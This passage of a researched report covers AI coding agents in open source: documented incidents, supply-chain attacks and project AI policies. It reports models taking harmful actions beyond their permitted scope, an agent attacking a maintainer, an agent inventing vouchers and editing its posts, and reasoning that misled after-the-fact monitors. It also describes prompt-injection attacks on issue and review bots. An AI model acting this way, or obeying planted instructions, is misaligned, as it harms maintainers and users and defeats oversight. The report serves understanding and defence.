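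Anthropic calls this behaviour reckless and the reasoning behind it biased, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found only weak signs that its statements were more confident than its internal state, so they can't say it was lying. The experiment with fresh copies is more persuasive, because the same model read the same evidence differently when it had no task to finish.

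The company then built a simulated version of the situation, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In every case the newer models first wrote that they were in a simulation, which was correct this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

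Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after it has acted, and they missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading their reasoning. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic emphasises that in its four incidents Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. That does not hold for AISI's test, in which the same model left messages for other agents, invented people to vouch for its code, and altered its earlier posts after someone exposed it. Anthropic plans to assess that case separately. It has also given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, so that METR can independently investigate Anthropic's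 four incidents. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident too.

### Who answered for each agent

| | matplotlib | AISI's test | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agent running? | An anonymous individual | AISI | Anthropic, with an exercise from an outside partner |
| What could outsiders see? | An account that was openly an agent's | Accounts posing as people | A package and the account that published it |
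| Who noticed? | The maintainer it attacked | A member of the public and a maintainer, then AISI | Anthropic, in a later search |
| Who told those affected? | The agent, by posting a link | AISI and GitHub | Anthropic |
| What followed? | The operator shut the agent down and deleted its machines | AISI stopped the tests and tightened its controls | Anthropic added tests, monitoring and rules for partners |

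In each case the public learned who or what was behind the agent because the operator chose to disclose it. Shambaugh had the agent's name, its blog and a complete chart of its GitHub activity, but still couldn't identify the person behind the account. The maintainers in AISI's test had even less information. If AISI hadn't disclosed its role, the maintainers would probably have attributed the episode to an ordinary criminal.

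Only the operator held the records needed to explain an agent's behaviour, and an operator who expects blame has an obvious reason to destroy them. AISI and Anthropic had full transcripts, so they could describe what their agents did and look for the causes. The transcripts also let Anthropic correct its first explanation, which had been too generous. MJ Rathbun's operator offered some recollections and a personality file, then destroyed the machines that might have confirmed them.

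The two institutions accounted for their conduct much better than the hobbyist did, but they also decided for themselves what the consequences should be. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing live monitoring. Anthropic has set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. These changes are sensible, but they give no say to the maintainer who spent time fending off the attack. Whether any of the victims would have a legal claim is a separate question.

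### What tests without safeguards show about ordinary agents

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Another of its incidents supports this view. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often. An agent asked to fix a plotting bug has no comparable reason to think its task includes breaking into systems.

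The missing filters also matter, though perhaps less than they seem to. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. But filters designed to detect hacking may well miss an insulting blog post or a false claim to have reviewed some code. Not every agent runs behind a company's filters, either. Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw agents use a mix of commercial and open models on personal computers, where no company can shut them down.

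The impossible task seems to be the part of these tests most relevant to ordinary coding agents. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and Anthropic's simulation offered no legitimate solution at all. An agent told to get its patches merged is in a similar position once a maintainer says no. It can give up or try to change the maintainer's mind. MJ Rathbun had ordinary instructions to find and fix bugs, along with a file telling it not to stand down, and it publicly attacked the maintainer. This is only one case, and its operator's account is unverified, but the attack happened outside a hacking exercise.

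None of the percentages show how often ordinary agents act this way. The 80% and 30% come from a situation that researchers designed to tempt the model. The public record can't show this either. Manita and Amari cite a security company's count of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet in February 2026, but one notorious blog post among that many installations doesn't show that such behavior is rare. People heard about the post because the agent signed it and sent its target the link. Nobody knows how many agents have posted a false endorsement that a maintainer believed.

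An experiment could narrow this down. Manita and Amari propose releasing autonomous agents on test repositories with policies of varying strictness and measuring how often the agents misbehave. For the results to apply to ordinary agents, the researchers would have to leave the normal safeguards on, give everyday instructions such as "fix this bug", and have someone play a maintainer who refuses the patch. They would also have to make the project and the maintainer convincing, since a model may behave differently when the situation looks simulated.

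## How have attackers exploited the agents that projects use?

Some open-source projects run their own agents to sort bug reports, review pull requests or write fixes. These agents have to read what strangers write, which exposes them to prompt injection.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Suppose Ana's compression library uses an agent to sort bug reports, and someone files a report whose title contains an instruction to run a command. The agent should treat the title as part of the report, but it may run the command. If it does, and it holds one of the project's tokens, which work like passwords, the attacker can do whatever that token permits. The logs will show the project's own account taking a permitted action.

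Ordinary scripts have a similar weakness. Many projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, when someone opens an issue or a pull request. If a workflow pastes a stranger's text into a command, the stranger may be able to run code. Programmers can prevent this by making the script handle the text only as data. There is no equally reliable fix for an agent, because its job is to understand the text and act on it.

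### Cline's issue bot

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude sorted new issues. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.

The developers had restricted the workflow's GitHub permissions, so it could read the code but not change it. But it shared a store of reusable files with the workflow that published nightly test versions, so an attacker who planted files there could reach the credentials for publishing Cline itself.

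The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. He recounts in *Clinejection* that he also emailed the company and messaged its chief executive, without success. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It then tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working Cline credentials. He passed this on to Cline, which told him it had revoked them all.

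On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. It stayed up for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports an estimated 4,000 downloads. Cline called the addition benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but that seems too generous, since users hadn't asked for an agent on their computers.

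Khan considers the issue bot the most obvious way for the attacker to have got the token, but this isn't certain. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test and reused it before Khan publicly disclosed the flaw. If so, the test gave the attacker a head start, but Cline had already had Khan's report for about four weeks.

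Cline accepted the blame, telling Khan that its response time was "unacceptable". It stopped using the shared store in its publishing workflows and changed how it publishes to npm. The npm listing for the bad release named Cline's own account as the publisher, but it also contained warning signs. StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for GitHub workflows, points out that an automated process normally published Cline's releases, but someone had published this one by hand. The release also lacked the usual signed record of where and how it was built.

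### An AI reviewer that refused

From 21 February to 2 March 2026, a GitHub account named "hackerbot-claw" attacked workflows in at least seven projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, accepts that description, while Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Sharma's post gives both four and six as the number of projects where the attacker ran code, and Cohen confirms three.

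Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security, suffered the most damage, although it had no agent for the attacker to trick. One of its workflows ran code from strangers' pull requests with access to a powerful token. Snyk, another security company, found that Aqua used this token in at least 33 workflows. The attacker took over the repository and deleted years of releases.

Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* describes an attack on the same workflow about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. A Trivy maintainer thought the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. If so, a person may have done some of the work credited to the agent.

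Aqua disclosed the attack on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but on 19 March an attacker used aqua-bot, a trusted automation account, to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a related GitHub tool to malicious code, copying the original authors' names and dates onto the forged commits. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) attributes the second attack to credentials that the company had failed to replace. Boost Security, correcting its earlier account, said it was still unclear how the attacker had regained access. Aqua has since tightened permissions and cut its use of long-lived tokens.

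One of the seven projects, ambient-code's "platform", had an AI reviewer. The attacker rewrote a file that Claude reads for information about the project, adding instructions to alter another file and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised this attempt and a subtler second one, refused both, and warned the maintainers.

The project's lax settings let any GitHub user start the review and gave the workflow permission to change code. But a separate list, which Sharma credits as a second barrier, restricted Claude to reading the pull request and commenting on it. This would have stopped Claude from altering the file, but because Claude could still comment, the project depended entirely on the model's judgement to prevent the false approval.

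That judgement varies, so a maintainer can't count on a refusal. When Khan tested his attack on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction every time. The two attacks were too different for a fair comparison of the models.

### Malicious code that calls the victim's agent

Attackers have also tried to use agents on the computers of people who install a project's software. In July 2025 someone added malicious code to the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding agent to the editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an automated build process held a GitHub token with too much access. The attacker used the token to commit the code, which was automatically included in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a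 notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

The attacker's code passed through Amazon's release process, but a syntax error stopped it from working and so protected customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported no changes to customers' systems. It replaced the credentials, withdrew the version containing the code and released a clean one. BeyondMachines reports that AWS first acknowledged the incident on 23 July, and that the attacker had contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called "AI security theater".

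A similar idea worked a month later, on 26 August, when attackers used a workflow flaw to steal an npm token from Nx, a popular tool for building software. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, Strumpflohner (2025) says the attackers published malicious versions for four hours. The malware searched victims' computers for passwords and keys, and also prompted any AI command-line tools it found there to look for valuable files. HackerNoobTips, a secondary source, reports that the tools followed the instructions on 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried this.

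The agents' contribution was probably small, because the malware also collected credentials by ordinary means. Attackers later used stolen credentials to make at least 6,700 private repositories public, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*. Nx now requires a person to approve every release.

### A malicious dependency in an agent's commit

On 28 February 2026, a commit that named Claude Opus as co-author added a dependency, an outside package that a program needs to run, to a developer's automated cryptocurrency trading project. The package contained no malicious code, but it installed a second package that stole credentials and could give attackers access to users' cryptocurrency wallets.

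In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) reported the case in April for the security company ReversingLabs. He links the attack to a North Korean group that had published more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. When npm removed one of the harmful packages, the group pointed the harmless-looking package at a replacement. He does not say how many people lost money.

Pezo argues that the group wrote its documentation to attract coding agents, and that the packages fooled agents more often than people. His evidence for the second claim is thin, since he found only two uses of the packages, both involving agents. His stronger point is that attackers can test a package description on the same model the victim uses, and revise it until the model recommends the package. Criminals have long tricked developers into installing bad packages, but they couldn't first test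 their tricks on the developer they were targeting.

The "Co-authored-by" line doesn't show whether Claude chose the package or the developer asked for it. Even a careful reader might have missed the problem, because the harmful code was in one of that package's dependencies.

### How much do agents add?

On 10 November 2026 an attacker began using stolen credentials for 4,837 GitHub accounts. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that the attacker opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories and ran a credential-stealing program in at least 1,806 of them. Nothing in the article suggests that the attacker tricked an agent. By comparison, hackerbot-claw succeeded in a few of the about 47,000 repositories it claimed to have scanned, according to SC Media.

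Attacks that don't involve agents can also be very small. The day before, thieves had used a project's stolen release credentials to publish a malicious package called bee-js. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives an estimate of about ten downloads. These cases show that attackers can reach thousands of projects without agents, but they can't show how risky it is to run an agent, because nobody has counted how many projects run one.

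Agents make it easier for attackers to reach a project's release system. Khan notes that every technique in the Cline attack was already known, but that attackers previously had to contribute code or compromise a maintainer to get that access. With Cline, they only had to open an issue. The attacker behind the xz backdoor spent more than two years earning comparable access.

Attackers can exploit coding tools without manipulating a model. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), a German news report, describes an analysis that the security company JFrog published on 26 October. A self-spreading program had planted settings files in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners. When a developer opened one of these projects in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code, the settings could start the malware. The weakness is that tools run commands supplied by a project, and it also affects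 ordinary editors such as VS Code. Whether a tool requires permission first depends on the product and its settings. JFrog couldn't tell how many developers were affected.

Attackers have also disguised their own commits as an agent's. In August 2026 a worm spread through 434 npm packages without needing any agent, but it committed its changes under Claude's name. GitHub labelled these commits "Verified" because it signs commits made through one of its own interfaces. Aguirre, in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, thinks the attackers were counting on developers no longer reading agents' commits closely. A project would have been wrong to blame Claude for those commits, or to blame the owners of the 4,837 stolen accounts.

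### Is the fault in the permissions or in the AI?

The OpenSSF, a security group within the Linux Foundation, responded to hackerbot-claw with an advisory about settings. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, wrote for the group that attackers "increasingly target weak repository settings rather than software bugs themselves". He recommends least privilege, which means giving each automated job only the access it needs. Among his measures are:

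- read-only access by default, and no write access for jobs that an outsider's pull request can start;
- separate workflows for testing and for releasing software;
- a maintainer's approval before an outsider's contribution can start a workflow;
- credentials that expire quickly; and
- human review of any change to the workflows themselves.

Most of the damage described here supports his argument. Trivy and Nx lost their credentials through workflows that would have been unsafe even without coding agents. The Amazon Q token had more access than it needed. Cline's issue bot did not need a shell, and Khan advised limiting it to reading files and using a few GitHub commands. Such limits barely hinder a project, because sorting bug reports is a narrow task.

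Cline's case also shows why least privilege is harder to apply to an agent. Its developers had limited the permissions that GitHub displays, but not what the agent could do with a shell. A fixed script normally does the same few things every time, which a maintainer can check. An agent with a shell can attempt anything the machine allows, so the maintainer has to foresee every way it could reach something valuable.

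A coding agent that fixes bugs needs some of this power because it has to run the program it is changing. It can do that on an isolated machine that holds no release credentials, and a person can submit the result. The Linux kernel's procedure for bug-finding assistants already leaves the sending to a person. An attacker might still trick the agent into writing a bad patch, but would then have to get it past a reviewer.

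Permissions explain what happened to the cryptocurrency project less well. An agent that writes software needs to be able to propose dependencies, and if Claude chose this one, it made a bad choice within its proper authority. The project could have required a person to approve each new package, but that person would have needed to check both the package and what it installed.

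## What rules have projects adopted, and why do they differ?

Projects can protect themselves from the agents they run by limiting those agents' permissions. For patches from strangers, maintainers rely on code review and contributor rules. Many projects have added rules about AI since 2023. Some refuse AI-generated code, some accept it if a named person understands it and takes responsibility for it, and some hold every patch to the same standard regardless of how the author produced it.

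### Refusing AI-generated code

The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to ban any content "created with the assistance of" AI language tools (Górny, 2024, *AI policy approved*). The council may revisit the ban if somebody makes a case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns, so flawless code alone would not be enough.

The original proposal to Gentoo's developers warned that companies had trained their models on huge amounts of copyrighted material, and that the output might include code Gentoo couldn't legally use. On quality, it acknowledged that the tools could help someone careful, but argued that Gentoo couldn't rely on all its contributors to be aware of the risks. That is a fair reason to apply the same rule to everyone, careful or not. The ban covers only Gentoo's own material, since Gentoo has little say over the projects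 whose software it packages.

NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, already required its developers to check the licence of someone else's code before committing it, and to ask the authors whether they wrote all of it and copied none. In May 2024, the project added to this rule that LLM output "is presumed to be tainted code" and needs prior written approval from core, the group that leads the project (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024). The addition makes sense because a developer can't get a dependable answer about copying from a model. It is not an absolute ban, and it resembles the argument that QEMU's developers drew from the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO).

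The developers of Servo, a browser engine, put reviewers' time first. In their contributing guide, which Willison (2025) quoted in May, they complained of "plausible-looking code that the contributor does not understand" and that nobody had tested properly. They added that a browser engine runs in a hostile environment, so contributors have to think about security as they write code, which the developers did not trust an AI tool to do. They also gave ethical reasons, describing harms that they did not want to perpetuate "even if only indirectly".

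Servo's ban had critics inside the project. A reviewer on the pull request that proposed it suggested allowing LLM content if the contributor had made reasonable efforts to check that the code was correct. By April 2025, Servo's technical steering committee had voted to relax the ban. In *generative ai in servo* (2025), a committee member who had helped to write the ban called the vote a mistake and objected that the committee had asked for the community's views only after voting. The member also argued that Servo's developers had already shown they could build a modern engine at a fraction of the big companies' costs, thanks to good tools, documentation and a strong community. The full ban was still in the contributing guide a month later.

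The developers of the Zig programming language have probably the strongest argument for refusing LLM-assisted contributions, because it applies even when the code is good. They see reviewing a newcomer's first patch as an investment in someone who may later help run the project. Robles and German quote them saying that reviewing LLM-assisted work "does nothing to help them add new, confident, trustworthy contributors".

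Some projects still choose to ban LLM-written contributions, even as models improve. NLnet Labs, which develops software for the internet's domain name system, revised its rules on 26 June 2026. Its *LLM POLICY* (2026) requires a human author for all code and documentation. It makes an exception for LLM-suggested fixes in bug or vulnerability reports, because these can help developers find the underlying problem.

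### Accepting it if a person answers for it

Fedora lets contributors use AI if they take responsibility for the result. BOSS adapted Fedora's policy for its own projects with small changes. Under the central clause, contributors vouch for the "quality, license compliance, and utility" of what they submit, and the contributor is always the author.

LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, has a more detailed rule. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the rule to a rise during 2025 in what the developers call nuisance contributions. According to It's FOSS, the developer Reid Kleckner first based his draft on Fedora's policy, but moved away from it after feedback, replacing vague phrases about owning a contribution with specific requirements for contributors.

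LLVM's developers require contributors to read and review everything an LLM produced, text as well as code, before asking anyone else to review it. Contributors should be confident that the patch is good enough to deserve a maintainer's time. The developers strongly recommend that contributors write the patch description themselves, with their reasons, their approach and anything they are unsure about, though contributors may use AI to translate or polish it. If a tool generated a substantial part of the patch, the developers expect the contributor to label it. The label is meant to help reviewers, and the developers say they don't intend to track which parts of the code an AI wrote.

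Under LLVM's policy, contributors should be able to answer questions about their work during review. The policy discourages them from passing a reviewer's comments to an LLM, on the ground that nobody learns anything that way, but it doesn't require them to answer without going back to the AI. Manita and Amari describe it as if it did, and they use this to argue that LLVM is stricter than the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act. The developers of Ghostty, a terminal program, do have the stricter rule. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes them as telling people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes "without the aid of AI tools".

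LLVM's developers also ban agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval, and give GitHub's "@claude" agent as an example. The ban covers bug reports, design proposals, security reports and review comments as well as code. Developers may choose to use a review tool that keeps a person involved, but it may not publish comments that no person has checked. After a public proposal, the project council approved one exception, a bot that uses LLMs to help maintain some of the build files.

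Another part of the rule reserves work for beginners. Maintainers mark some small, non-urgent problems as "good first issue" so that newcomers can learn the code by fixing them. Even experienced contributors may not use AI on these, because an automated fix takes away a newcomer's chance to learn and adds little to the project. Six of the projects that Robles and German studied, including Firefox, protect such issues.

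All of this follows from the LLVM developers' "golden rule" that a patch should be worth more to the project than the time reviewers spend on it. They call a patch that fails this test "extractive". One of their examples of a good contribution includes a formal proof from Alive2, a program that checks compiler optimisations. A reviewer can rely on a machine-checked proof without knowing who wrote the patch or how much they understood.

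The OpenInfra Foundation also requires an accountable author, but it welcomes AI tools. Under its revised policy, "neither a higher nor a lower bar applies" to a patch because its author used a tool, so reviewers may not reject a patch merely because it carries a disclosure label. A project can therefore require an accountable person and still judge the code by its usual standard.

### Matplotlib's ban on autonomous contributions

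Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* allows people to use AI to understand existing code, get ideas for a solution, and translate or proofread their comments. Bots and agents may not interact with the project directly, whether by opening issues or pull requests or by commenting on GitHub or the project's forum. Maintainers may ban users who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI or report them to GitHub. They close AI-generated pull requests for beginner issues. MJ Rathbun's patch would break two of these rules, because an agent submitted it and the issue was meant for beginners.

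The guide also tells people not to use AI for problems they couldn't have solved without it. This is stricter than LLVM's rule, under which Ana could learn enough from her agent to explain a fix that would have been beyond her a week earlier. Matplotlib's condition protects reviewers from people who lack the skills for the problem they took on, but nobody can check whether a contributor has met it, and it rules out one of the better uses of AI, learning to do something new.

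In February 2026, developers of NuttX, a small operating system for embedded devices, began voting on whether to copy matplotlib's policy almost word for word. One participant wanted to rewrite the final paragraph so that maintainers could ban people who posted low-value material through agents, while "keeping the path open for good use". The disagreement is over whether projects should object to all unattended agents or only to those that do poor work.

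### Judging the code by the usual standard

The developers of ClickHouse, a database, don't ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. Hora and Robbes quote them comparing AI to "an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard" (an IDE is a program for editing and testing code). Yang and colleagues quote the maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a set of extensions for the command line, as saying they are "not interested in policing tooling". Contributors to curl, a program for transferring data, have the same duties on quality and licensing whether or not they use AI. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* lets maintainers close unproductive pull requests "regardless of whether AI tools were used or not", and block people who keep sending them.

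The argument for this approach is that projects already had rules against bad patches. Users gain nothing when a maintainer refuses a change that is correct, tested and wanted, and the maintainer can reject any other change without working out who or what wrote it. A rule based on quality also avoids excluding people who rely on AI to write in a foreign language or fill a gap in their knowledge. Robles and German recommend including these people as one of their principles.

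These projects still expect a person to be responsible for each contribution. The Oh My Zsh maintainers say they are interested in accountability, and curl's developers leave it to contributors to make sure they submit no unlicensed code. MJ Rathbun wanted more when it demanded that matplotlib "judge the code, not the coder", since a project would then have to consider an agent's contribution even if no person were responsible for it.

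### Debian's vote

Debian's developers put all three approaches to a vote in August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) lists eight proposals. At one end, a proposal would have banned LLM contributions by amending the Social Contract, the project's founding statement of principles. At the other, a proposal neither endorsed nor prohibited generative AI. Voters ranked the options, and the winner beat each of the others head to head. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) records 425 votes from an electorate of 1,045.

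Debian chose the neutral statement, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", under which AI is "neither exempt from nor subject to special rules". Its supporters argued that AI tools let volunteers spend more of their limited time on work that needs expertise and judgement. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and anyone planning automated changes to many packages should discuss them first and have a person oversee the process. Debian encourages contributors to disclose AI use but does not require it.

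| Proposal | Votes preferring it to the winner | Votes preferring the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Allow AI with conditions, including disclosure | 148 | 203 |
| Avoid LLMs because of climate damage | 154 | 244 |
| Disallow AI output in direct contributions | 139 | 251 |
| Ban LLM contributions through the Social Contract | 115 | 287 |

The ban needed three votes in favour for every vote against, but received 144 for and 257 against. The milder proposal to keep AI output out of direct contributions did better. Voters preferred it to passing nothing by 213 to 192, and more than a third of those who expressed a preference between it and the winner ranked it higher. The closest contest was between two proposals that both allowed AI, and one of the clearest differences between them was whether contributors should have to disclose their use of it.

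Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* observes that Debian added no new check and restated its reliance on human review. It's FOSS reports that Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded four of the more restrictive proposals, resigned over the result. The resolution lets Debian change its position later without another vote. Even the strictest proposal exempted software that Debian packages from other projects, so a Debian system would have contained AI-written code even if that proposal had passed.

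### What the surveys found

*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, covers the policies of 70 foundations and projects as of March. The list began with 32 and grew as readers suggested more. It records whether each organisation allows AI, bans it or is undecided, whether the main worry is quality, copyright or ethics, what contributors must disclose, and when the policy began. The list is a useful directory, but it can't show what a typical project does because it includes only organisations that RedMonk or its readers noticed.

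Hora and Robbes sampled more systematically, taking the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits, were not copies of other projects and were active in 2026. They searched the contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM", removed false matches by hand, and found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 92 (78%) allow AI, so about 9% of the sampled repositories have a policy that allows it. They found no AI policy in the other 882, whose maintainers may be content, undecided or dealing with AI informally.

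They also report that 74% of the policies require a person to be involved and 51% require disclosure. The disclosure figure is probably a little high, because they cite Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, as an example of a requirement, but its developers only "encourage" contributors to disclose AI use.

Yang and colleagues, at Peking University, studied how projects turn their worries into rules. They screened 800 popular repositories, found 37 with rules on AI, and followed links from those to 30 more. Two of the researchers classified each of the 67 by its main approach. They judged that 14 prohibit AI, 40 set conditions on its use, and 13 rely on ordinary quality standards. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed mostly over whether a project was setting special conditions for AI or restating its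 usual standards, which suggests that this boundary is blurred in practice.

The same study identifies 12 strategies in four groups. Projects limit what they accept through bans, disclosure rules and licence checks. They ask for evidence that someone has done the work, as Kornia, a computer-vision library, does by requiring test logs. They ration reviewers' time, as Jaeger, a monitoring tool, does by allowing newcomers only a few open pull requests at once. Some also change the environment in which they receive contributions. Zig's developers, for example, left GitHub for another host, partly because GitHub kept promoting AI features. Projects can combine these approaches, and 43% of those that set conditions also ban some kinds of AI contribution outright.

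Robles and German combined Hora and Robbes's 118 policies with a list of 106 that volunteers had collected. After removing duplicates, they had 209 projects, of which 42 (20%) prohibit AI. They used Claude Code for a first classification and then checked every case by hand. In the volunteers' list alone, 36% of projects prohibit AI, so the share depends heavily on which projects are sampled. Robles and German say their figures don't estimate how common any rule is across open source.

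They mainly aimed to develop a framework to help projects write policies. It treats a review as effort that can bring three benefits: a useful change, protection of the project's design, or a new long-term contributor. On this basis, they recommend that projects protect maintainers' attention, keep a path open for newcomers, and set different expectations for different kinds of change. The framework is a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet tested whether projects that follow it do better.

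### Scoring six policies

Manita and Amari scored six policies on six dimensions, from 0 if the policy leaves the subject out to 5 if it sets a mandatory rule on agents and somebody can check or enforce that rule.

| Dimension | SymPy | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | Apache | Linux Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
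| Human oversight | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maintainer workload | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 30) | 12 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 7 |

The rows are more useful than the totals. SymPy and matplotlib have rules on human oversight but almost nothing on licensing, which is nearly the reverse of Apache and the Linux Foundation. Manita and Amari take these to be two kinds of policy that solve different problems, legal claims for foundations and the burden of review for project communities. Changing a few disputed marks would not remove this contrast.

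The totals are only a rough way to compare the policies, because adding the marks assumes that a point for disclosure is worth as much as a point for enforcement. Matplotlib and OpenInfra, for example, both get 18 for policies that have little in common. The scale also rewards detailed rules about using AI, so Gentoo's two-sentence ban would probably score close to zero, although it is stricter than any policy in the table.

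Manita and Amari did the scoring themselves and don't report how often they agreed. They recommend that independent raters repeat the scoring before anyone treats the scale as stable. Manita had also written the proposed amendment to SymPy's policy, so he was scoring a text he had tried to change. Another rater might well give LLVM more than two points for protecting maintainers' time, since its developers have a label for extractive patches and a standard reply for asking contributors to justify them.

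Six policies chosen to represent distinct positions can't show what is usual elsewhere. Manita and Amari describe protection against excessive volume as universally absent, but Jaeger's limit on open pull requests is that kind of protection. The scores, which are from May 2026, also go out of date quickly. OpenInfra's three points for responsibility would probably now be four, because its revised policy explicitly excludes autonomous submissions with no accountable person. Most importantly, the scores describe only what a policy contains, so a project with 20 points may have no fewer bad patches than one with seven.

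### Which objections would better agents weaken?

Robles and German sorted the 42 projects that prohibit AI by their main reason. Eighteen put code quality first, 16 legal uncertainty and eight ethics. Most gave several reasons, with 34 mentioning the burden on maintainers, 24 copyright and 14 the training of contributors. The projects that simply permit AI gave no reasons, so surveys of policy texts are much better at explaining why projects prohibit AI than why they permit it.

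If agents wrote better code, objections about quality would weaken most, and to some extent they already have. Gentoo's proposal was about tools such as ChatGPT and Bard as they were in early 2024, before the coding agents that de Icaza and Torvalds now find useful. The burden on reviewers would also ease, but not disappear. The maintainer described earlier, who can read ten patches a week and receives 20, would merge ten a week if all 20 were worth merging, compared with six before agents arrived. Her queue would still grow by ten patches a week, and some correct patches would add features that nobody wanted. Shambaugh told MJ Rathbun that as AI became more reliable, the case for requiring a person would change, and so would matplotlib's policies.

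More capable models would hardly change the legal objections, because a flawless patch can still be copied from existing code. NetBSD's developers lack a trustworthy account of where AI-generated code came from. A better model doesn't necessarily provide one, and a clear court ruling would help more.

Concern for newcomers might even grow as agents get better at small fixes, because beginners could more easily submit a fix without learning anything, and maintainers could infer less about a contributor from a good patch. Projects may need fewer new maintainers if agents can do the maintaining, but a project that stopped training people because it expected this would have trouble reversing that decision. Reserving a few beginner issues, as LLVM does, lets a project keep training people with little disruption, because those issues aren't urgent.

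Ethical objections don't depend on the quality of the code. The developers of postmarketOS, a phone operating system, object to how AI companies treat workers and to the energy and water their systems use, and Debian's climate proposal called the environmental damage a "deal-breaker". Licensed training data or cleaner power might address some of these objections. Tools that wrote better code would probably make the harm worse in their view, since more people would use them. Robles and German likewise expect projects with ethical objections to be the least likely to change their minds as the technology improves.

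Almost no policy distinguishes between kinds of change. Of the 209 projects, only DuckDB, a database, explicitly treats bug fixes differently from new features. Its reasoning is that a reviewer can check a fix against the bug but needs design judgement to assess a feature. Several projects that accept AI-written code, including NumPy and SymPy, prohibit AI-written bug reports for a similar reason. They can test code, but an invented bug looks real until somebody has spent time trying to reproduce it. As agents improve, rules that distinguish between kinds of contribution seem likely to stay useful longer than a single rule for everything an AI writes.

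## Can the rules be enforced against agents?

The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, address one of their rules to agents themselves. They tell any fully autonomous agent not to contribute, and to edit its memory to remove llama.cpp from its list of targets. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) quote the rule in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, a study of 281 AI policies. Such a rule takes almost no effort to write, but it works only if agents read and obey it. If they don't, the project has to stop their patches some other way.

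### Testing agents on real projects' rules

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents obey. Their benchmark from July, RepoComplianceBench, consists of 106 real issues from 49 repositories with written AI rules. Each issue tests one kind of rule:

- Refuse: the project bans AI contributions, so the agent should decline.
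- Disclose: the agent must state truthfully which AI did the work.
- Verify: the agent must run the checks that the project requires.
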